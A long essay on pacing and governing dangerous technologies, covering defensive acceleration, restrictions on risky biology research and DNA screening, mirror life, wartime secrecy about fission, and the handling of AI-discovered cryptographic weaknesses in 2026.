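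To show what this would be like, they compress the century after 1925 into a decade. The first test of an atomic bomb comes around 200 days after fission is discovered. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

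MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about faster technological change because people would not speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just happen faster. They compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If a century of change were compressed into a decade, the backlog would gain one threat a year instead of one a decade, and a response that took thirteen years would not finish before the decade ended.

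MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and simulations of biology the most, and drug trials and other slow experiments less. AI might design a vaccine in days, but it would still take months to learn whether the vaccine was safe. AI advisers might greatly improve political decisions, but leaders would still need time to think and parliaments would still have timetables. They think governments can't wait for AI's help to agree on how to share power and to reform slow institutions, and must do both before the acceleration begins. They also suggest building AI tools for negotiation and collective decisions now, and removing rules that would keep governments from using them.

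The slow steps soon take up most of the response time. Suppose half of a thirteen-year response is research, which AI makes ten times faster, and the other half is negotiation, which stays the same. The response still takes about seven years. If one new threat appears each year, that leaves about seven uncontrolled, as in the third row of the table. Even instant research would only reduce that number to six and a half.

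### Whether checking keeps up

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, has already run into a limit of this sort. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Two years later the figure was 40,363, so a doubling that had taken eight years now took two. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

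On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while the site improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi objected the next day that the limit makes the pace of science depend on how much free time volunteers have. Avasthi (2026) argues that researchers with AI tools can now get from one question to the next in days, and that they still choose the questions and judge the results themselves.

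The cap did not stop the growth, at least at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported about 42,000 new papers in October. The cap limits each author's submissions, so the total can still rise if more authors submit.

This is useful but indirect evidence that people can produce papers faster than others can check them, because arXiv's moderators decide whether a paper belongs on the site and don't look for catastrophic dangers. Checking also doesn't always lag. Volunteers using Lean to check every step certified the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis in only a day, but no such program can certify that nobody will misuse a biology paper.

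### Putting protection first

If a countermeasure is ready before the threat arrives, the threat never adds to the backlog. Bostrom proposed aiming for this in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which introduced the term "differential technological development". He thought that preventing a technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible, but that people could influence which technologies came first. For example, he wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective equipment, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible.

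In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They distinguish technologies that make another technology safer, such as automatic shutdown systems for reactors; technologies that defend against it, such as vaccines against viruses; and technologies that replace it, such as the new refrigerants that replaced CFCs. They modelled the principle on climate policy, in which governments have favoured low-emission energy for decades without trying to slow engineering in general.

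In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He would speed up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and protection against pandemics, and he wants many people to control them. Winter and Bullock describe the aim as avoiding a future in which a few actors develop transformative AI in secret.

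Buterin's first version relied mainly on speeding up protection. In a January 2025 follow-up, he also considered what to do if protection came too late. He suggested legal liability for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He meant the cut to buy time to prepare, which brings defensive acceleration closer to the proposals for pacing AI.

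Speeding up protection is much easier to arrange than delaying danger, since one funder can do it alone. If one new threat appears each year, having protection ready in advance for half of them would cut the backlog from 13 to six and a half, even without delaying any dangers.

### Protection that turns out to be dangerous

Anyone who wants to change the order of inventions has to predict what people will do with them. For example, refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that could poison people or catch fire, and chemists developed CFCs as a safe substitute. A funder who wanted protective technology first would have sped up their development, not knowing that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

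Governments have not been good at this sort of prediction. Winter and Bullock mention a 1992 American law on home music recording that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They conclude that governments should prepare for many possible futures rather than one. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes flexible rules as one way out of Collingridge's dilemma, but also proposes predicting possible futures early, including how people would react to different regulations.

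Supporters of differential development can answer that they do not need to predict everything. Sandbrink and colleagues think that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects, and that changing the order can still help after a dangerous technology has begun to spread. Substitutes for CFCs, for example, came later and still solved the problem. Some protections also work without any forecast. Cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of airborne germs whether or not anyone has identified them, and knowing how to clean it is close to the general knowledge that Deutsch has in mind. The reply is weaker for a danger that does all its damage when it first appears and that no general protection would stop.

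Protective research can also help attackers. A laboratory may have to grow a dangerous virus to test a vaccine, and a list of flaws in a computer system is as useful to a thief as to the owner. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They note that releasing a similar model to everyone without warning would probably have been legal and could have done serious harm.

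Who gets a technology first can matter as much here as which technology is invented first. If the owners of the software get the model first, they can repair many of the flaws before criminals find them. Funders can also prefer protections that reveal very little to an attacker, such as better masks or ventilation. Some useful defences will still require dangerous experiments, but plenty of the work can be done without them.

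Missile shields are a harder case. A country that trusted its shield might be more willing to attack first because it would fear retaliation less. Its rivals might feel pressure to strike before the shield was finished. Faster work on defence could therefore produce the safe first strike that Bostrom warns about, even if the shield itself never harmed anyone.

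## Restrict one danger at a time, as biology has tried to do

Some dangers will appear before there is any protection against them, and then people have to restrict the dangerous work itself. Biologists have tried this for half a century. They have paused some experiments, lost public funding for others, checked who buys synthetic DNA, and promised not to build one particular new form of life. Each restriction was meant to let the rest of biology continue.

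### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually grew the combination, known as recombinant DNA, in a laboratory strain of a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some of them began to worry about their own plans, because a bacterium that carried genes from a tumour virus, or a new resistance to antibiotics, might escape from the laboratory and infect people.

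In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked scientists around the world to put off the two kinds of experiment that worried it most. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force and did not cover the rest of molecular biology. Laboratories appear to have followed it.

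The committee also asked for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). The meeting's *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that the techniques promised to revolutionise molecular biology but had no practical use yet.

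The participants replaced the pause with rules that required better-sealed laboratories, and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, for experiments they judged riskier. They still opposed doing the few most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines for the work it funded. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's rules as the model for the NIH's present guidelines, but notes that people still dispute the meeting's wider implications.

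The pause lasted seven months, but some experiments waited much longer because laboratories had to build sealed rooms and develop weakened bacteria. Some work on tumour viruses had to wait until the NIH relaxed its rules in 1979. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up part of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months. The delay to patients was probably small, though. Human insulin from recombinant bacteria won approval in 1982, and by then the NIH had freed most experiments from the strict rules.

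Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA. The precautions may have worked, but laboratories later dropped most of them and did far more experiments, still without a known epidemic, which suggests that the danger was never large. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it.

So we can't learn much from Asilomar about whether restraint prevents catastrophes, but it does show that scientists can stop, learn something and start again. In Sunstein's terms, they took an option, giving up some months of research for the chance to find out how real the danger was. Their case was also easy, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those that could depended on public money, and hardly any company had a product to defend. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, which left out the people least likely to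 follow voluntary rules.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Influenza researchers posed a harder problem, because some wanted to learn how a virus becomes more dangerous. In 2011 scientists in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made versions of a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. They hoped to learn which natural changes in the virus health officials should watch for. Critics thought this gain-of-function research was not worth the risk that such a virus would escape.

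In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at US government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for some of this research. The pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier for mammals to catch. Studies of the viruses as they occur in nature could generally continue. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them, so the definition had covered work that officials wanted to continue.

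In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Funding agencies had to send a panel in the health department any proposal for work they expected to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", one likely to spread widely and cause severe disease. Agencies sent only a handful over the next few years. Outsiders couldn't tell whether dangerous proposals had become rare or the agencies were reading the definition narrowly.

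This became a public dispute over American funding for experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. NIH officials said the work fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that the viruses infected people. Critics in Congress said it was plainly gain-of-function research. Much of the argument was about what to call the experiments, which determined whether anyone should have reviewed them.

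A better definition is hard to write. A rule that applies before an experiment has to depend on what scientists expect to happen, and they do the experiment because they aren't sure. A list of named pathogens is easier to apply but misses dangerous changes to anything not on it. A definition based on outcomes covers new pathogens, but two honest reviewers can disagree about whether it covers the same proposal.

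A broad definition also catches a lot of harmless work. Suppose 20 projects out of 10,000 are dangerous, and reviewers using a broad definition stop 90% of those and 5% of the rest. They would stop 517 projects, of which 18 were dangerous. With a narrower definition, they might stop only 0.1% of the harmless projects but also only half of the dangerous ones. They would then stop about 20 projects, half of them dangerous, and let ten dangerous ones go ahead. Which definition is better depends on how much harm those ten could do.

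American policy has moved towards broad restrictions. In 2024 the Biden administration drew up rules that were to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace them and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order defined such research more broadly than before, but that the deadlines for new restrictions had passed and the NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a notice from June 2025 about terminating or suspending projects under the order. Scientists worked under these temporary arrangements for more than a year before the government settled its policy.

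The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office, the policy bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and for "international research of concern". The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* defines the second category as work in foreign countries of concern or by foreign entities of concern. Before a project begins, everyone responsible for it must attest that it falls outside the banned categories, and an independent body will review potentially dangerous work. Scientists may still do basic research, publish it, and develop vaccines and treatments.

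Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the older rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones are based on what the research could lead to. The definition covers seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The 2011 flu experiments easily fit this definition. But scientists also study drug resistance to treat ordinary infections, so which studies are restricted depends heavily on how much added danger reviewers think is too much.

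The policy is less strict about work done on computers. Officials will monitor the use of AI in biology, but the policy does not call for banning its use in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less ready for outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology made a similar complaint, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*, which adds that privately funded scientists may also face new reporting duties. The ban applies only to federal money, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates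 that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

It is hard to say whether twelve years of changing rules have made anyone safer. People still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident, so they can't agree on whether the rules have already failed. Forecasts of engineered pandemics differ too widely to show how much risk a ban would remove. The burden on scientists is clearer, because they have had to work under four sets of federal rules since 2014, and each set defined the restricted research differently.

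### Screening orders for DNA

Checking orders for synthetic DNA avoids part of this problem, because a company can compare a sequence with known dangerous ones without predicting how an experiment will turn out. If it finds a match, it asks who the customer is and why they need the DNA. It can then fill, refuse or report the order. Nearly all customers place orders that match nothing, so they notice little.

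The danger became public in 2002, when scientists in New York State made a live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and one of them described the work as a warning. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* how a few companies began to check DNA orders voluntarily around that time. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a short, deliberately low-risk piece of smallpox DNA sent to a house in London. Five large suppliers formed a consortium with a common screening standard in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance the next year.

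Meanwhile, the price of the DNA for the polio experiment fell from $300,000 in 2002 to less than $1,000 now, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Lower prices leave companies with less money for checks. A supplier that skips checks can charge less than one that does them, though the checks benefit everyone.

*Competitive Compliance* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) cites experts who think 20% of orders for synthetic nucleic acids go unscreened. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be right if a few large companies handle most of the orders and some small ones screen without advertising it. Even if 80% of orders are screened, a criminal can choose a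 small supplier that doesn't screen.

Companies that screen orders can also do it badly. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a made-up organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the consortium. The Institute for Progress says the methods of a 2025 study of this sort were hotly debated, but that several unpublished tests also found screening inadequate.

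Screening can still help if some suppliers don't do it. The Institute for Progress modelled how a criminal might behave and found that the benefit was small until more than half of suppliers screened, then grew rapidly until about 80% did. If 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders, a criminal who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of getting caught on the first try. If only 20% screen, the chance is 18%.

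At either level, someone who knows which suppliers don't screen faces no risk of being caught by screening. The Institute for Progress therefore wants to keep criminals from knowing which suppliers screen. It cites LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had LoJack, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it.

The newest American rules will make guessing somewhat easier, because researchers have to know which suppliers they may use. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy for everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, they will have to buy their synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, check every order of 50 or more DNA letters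 with software that a federal standards agency has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will have to refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

王 (2026) gathered American specialists' reactions to the new rules in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper report. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the standards agency would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that nobody would notice a dangerous purchase if a customer split it among several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules don't cover the many DNA-making machines already in laboratories. She would also spend more on vaccines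 and hospitals, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

Privately funded laboratories remain outside the policy. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write binding rules, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next session. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reprints an open letter from June that also calls for a legal requirement. Industry support is unusual but understandable, since a rule for everyone would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones.

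In Britain, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what the government expects of companies, but compliance is voluntary. Ministers were considering a law by August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its Biotech Act in December 2025. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt the proposal in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

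China has about a third of the suppliers that make gene-length DNA and no national screening rules, although some of its largest companies have joined the consortium. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could still affect much of the world, because buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of purchases and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a domestic requirement could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. In the Institute for Progress's model, the benefits begin to rise at about that share, but the model counts suppliers, not orders, so the comparison is rough.

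Screening seems to cost research very little. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. It also cites a British analysis that found £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, or a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies a yearly cost of about £60 million. The estimated benefit depends on how many pandemics screening would prevent, which nobody knows. No one is known to have made a weapon from synthetic DNA, so screening has no known failures or clear successes.

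### Mirror life

DNA screening began after scientists had already built a virus. With mirror life, biologists tried to stop much earlier. Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms. A mirror bacterium would use only the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice it. Its natural enemies might not be able to attack it either. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals and plants, and that nobody could recall it. They thought building one would take at least a decade.

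Some of the signers had wanted to build a mirror cell themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one with public funding and stopped after she learned about the danger. The warning is more credible than one from outsiders because she and others gave up their own research. The signers asked funders not to support attempts to create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

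The benefits they gave up are real but fairly narrow. Drugs made of mirror molecules could last longer because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. A mirror cell might produce such drugs cheaply, and building one would teach biologists a good deal about how life works. But chemists can already make the smaller molecules without a living cell, and the warning did not call for restricting that research. Gardiner's precautionary rule supports giving up the organism, since most of the benefits are available without it.

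Institutions have mostly agreed with the warning. Scientists discussed it in February 2025 at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, and again that June at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. These are promises and recommendations, and no treaty forbids trying to create mirror cells for peaceful purposes.

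Some critics doubt the threat because they suspect that a mirror bacterium would struggle to feed itself when most food has the wrong form for it. The scientists behind the warning think it could find enough. Nobody can safely settle this by building one. Other critics worry that the restraint will spread to other research. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are still far off and that people should distinguish work on them from useful research on mirror molecules.

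Much of this disagreement is about the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that builds proteins. It would let chemists make large mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror cell. Banning only the mirror cell would give up little now, but others could still do nearly all the work towards making one. They would be stopped sooner by a ban on the ribosome, which would also give up many more of the benefits. Biologists will have to choose between these bans while the danger is still theoretical.

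### A ban without inspectors

Adamala and her colleagues stopped by choice, which a state that wants a weapon is unlikely to do. In March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting, the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they remained free to study pathogens for medicine and defence. The treaty set up no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

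The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and broke it from the start. It enlarged its weapons programme in the 1970s and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them used the new genetic techniques, and the rules that Western biologists had agreed at Asilomar had no effect in these laboratories, where they were most needed.

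In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued for years about whether to believe them. A senior scientist from Biopreparat defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

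The treaty probably did some good elsewhere, since most of its members seem never to have started such a programme, and a government that does has to hide it. Adding inspections has proved very difficult. Countries negotiated an inspection system for several years until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would still miss cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons, so a visit may prove little unless inspectors also see records and talk freely to staff.

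The table compares the treaty with the four earlier measures.

| Danger | How early people saw it | How separable it was from useful work | How well others could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | As the first experiments began | Well, because the rules varied with the risk | Fairly well, since few laboratories could do the work and most had public funding |
| More dangerous pathogens | Publicly, only after scientists had made some | Poorly, because the same experiments may help to prepare for outbreaks | Fairly well for federal grants, poorly elsewhere |
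| Misuse of synthetic DNA | After scientists made a virus, but before any known attack | Well, because most orders match nothing dangerous | Partly, since many suppliers fall outside any binding rule |
| Mirror life | At least a decade before anyone could build it | Well for the organism, less well for the tools that lead to it | Probably well for now, because few laboratories could try |
| State biological weapons | Long before the treaty, because states had already made them | Poorly, because vaccine and weapons work use similar equipment | Very badly, because the treaty has no inspectors |

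## Withhold dangerous findings, as with fission in 1940 and cryptography in 2026

The restrictions in biology mostly apply to experiments and materials. Scientists can also continue the research but limit who learns the results. This gives up less than a ban, because the people who know the finding can still use it. But it works only until someone leaks the finding or discovers it independently.

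Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. The information may be detailed, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or just a general idea. A physicist who hears that splitting uranium might power a bomb can start to work out the rest. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to a public fact can also be dangerous, since people who want to do harm may not know which facts matter.

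Details are easier to hold back than ideas, but defenders may need them too. After bird flu experiments in 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave details of the mutations out of papers on the work. Health officials wanted those details for monitoring wild viruses, and nobody found a practical way to share them only with the people who needed them. The board changed its advice in March 2012, after the scientists revised the papers, and both appeared in full.

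### Fission

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those could set off two more atoms, then four, and so on. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British navy to keep it secret.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found evidence in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and they published it in January. Physicists then wanted to know whether the splitting released spare neutrons. On 2 February 1939 Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris, and suggested that physicists keep the result to themselves if it did. The Paris group found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams in New York, had found them too and asked their journal to hold their papers. Szilard's friends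 cabled Paris to propose that all the teams withhold their results, but Joliot-Curie refused, partly because American newspapers had already reported related work. The New York teams then let the journal publish their papers.

On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons for each split atom, which was too high but easily enough for a chain reaction. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a new explosive. The same papers also alerted physicists in Britain, so silence would have delayed both sides. That silence probably would not have lasted long, because Hahn's result was public and several laboratories were doing the obvious next experiment.

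A year later, with Europe at war, physicists in the United States were more willing to keep quiet. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on uranium before printing them. The system was voluntary. Authors who agreed to wait would keep the credit, because their papers would eventually appear with their original dates. The system came slightly too late to stop an important paper in June 1940, in which two physicists in California announced element 93, which pointed towards plutonium. British scientists protested against its publication.

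Szilard had already persuaded Fermi, who thought the secrecy absurd, to withhold a result about graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and Szilard's measurements in the spring of 1940 showed that very pure graphite would work. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans chose heavy water instead. They got it from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers later attacked. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

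Historians dispute how much the withheld result mattered. In the older account, Bothe's mistake kept Germany from building a reactor, and German scientists would have corrected it had they seen Fermi's numbers. The historian Mark Walker and others point out that some German scientists suspected impurities, and that army officials thought purer graphite would cost too much when heavy water seemed available. By 1942 the army had also decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. American work on the bomb cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, so even with a working reactor, Germany would have been far from a weapon. Withholding the result may have delayed a German reactor, but it probably did not prevent a German bomb.

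The silence was also a clue to the secret work. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked in American journals for reactions to a discovery he had made about uranium. He found almost nothing on fission from any of the leading physicists, concluded that they were working in secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Historians disagree about how much his letter achieved, since Soviet spies had already sent Moscow reports of the British work. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and historians often credit its spies with speeding up the work by a year or two.

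### The lattice results that Anthropic published

Most secure internet traffic depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, a code from 1977, relies on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve codes rely on another hard problem and use shorter keys. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved replacements. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Codes meant to resist quantum computers are called post-quantum cryptography.

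AI systems began to find new attacks on codes in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. Neither attack affected a system in use. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better because people were still choosing the new codes and AI could test them first.

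On 30 November Anthropic published a larger set of results on lattices. Two weeks earlier it had shown them to several outside cryptographers, who assessed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum attack on lattices with a repeating structure, including the type that NIST's standards use. Its running time is "quasi-polynomial", so it grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. For example, when n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, a quasi-polynomial running time of n^(log₂ n) steps rises from 2^100 to 2^121, while an exponential one of 2^n steps rises from 2^1024 to 2^2048.

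This does not make the attack usable. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks need. The speed-up applies as each block of the lattice grows, but the standards keep the block size at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, though nobody knows whether that will threaten real systems. CIRG advises people to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old codes with far fewer operations. It also recommends combining codes that rely on different mathematics.

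Publishing these results carried little risk, since nobody can carry out the attack. It also gave the people who choose codes an early warning about lattices with the repeating structure, and some evidence in favour of lattices without it, because Anthropic found no better attack on those.

### The weaknesses that nobody has published

Two days later the US government announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries that weakened some codes now in use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Officials said there was no immediate, widespread threat.

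In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes.

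In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results that Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to replace older codes faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the reassurance seems to cover only the published lattice work, and that NIST named no vulnerable code.

Outsiders soon made their own guesses. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the wording of the NSA's guidance with its usual advice and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one such curve, was broken. Officials could hardly avoid giving such clues. If they tell defenders which codes to replace first, they also tell attackers where to look, much as Flerov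 inferred what American physicists were doing from the silence in the journals.

Cryptographers may call a code "broken" even when cracking it remains impractical. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 11 trillion years. If a new method cut that to 2^100 steps, the same machine would still need about 40,000 years, but cryptographers would call the code broken because it was less secure than claimed. Nobody without access to the secret finding knows how large the real reduction is.

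### Withholding a result or stopping the research

Some reports say that the government went beyond secrecy and asked companies to pause research. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a 30 November article in The Information, which reported that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, adds that the NSA was considering security clearances for the researchers and a "first look" at important findings.

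The accounts do not fully agree. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed the stories about a requested pause.

One advantage of a pause over secrecy is that nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been found. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials fear that China could steal their work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees it.

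Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the need for secrecy and careful disclosure when defenders need time to respond, but not for a pause in research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust codes because researchers have tried for decades to break them and failed, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. OpenAI reportedly told its researchers to avoid fields including lattice problems, which underlie the codes that everyone is supposed to adopt. A pause that broad would stop them from testing those codes.

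The NSA's reported rules would let some research continue under tighter control, but they would shut out many people who could help. AI companies employ foreign cryptographers, and one Reuters source said some of them could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. An agency that reads foreign messages has a reason to leave a useful weakness unfixed. In this case, though, the NSA publicly urged people to replace the old codes, and did so sooner than the companies had expected.

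### How long a secret lasts

A withheld finding stays secret only until the first rival group discovers it. If each group would need two years on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the secret lasts an average of two years with one rival and three months with eight.

Some secrets in cryptography have lasted much longer than others. In 1973 a mathematician at Britain's code-breaking agency found the method behind RSA, and three academics published it only four years later. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, secret until academics published it around 1990. Its engineers had discovered the attack by 1974 while designing a cipher for the US government, strengthened the cipher against it, and kept quiet after talking to the NSA. IBM's cipher resisted the attack well, but designers elsewhere had not known to defend against it. FEAL, a cipher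 published by engineers in Japan in 1987, turned out to be very weak against it.

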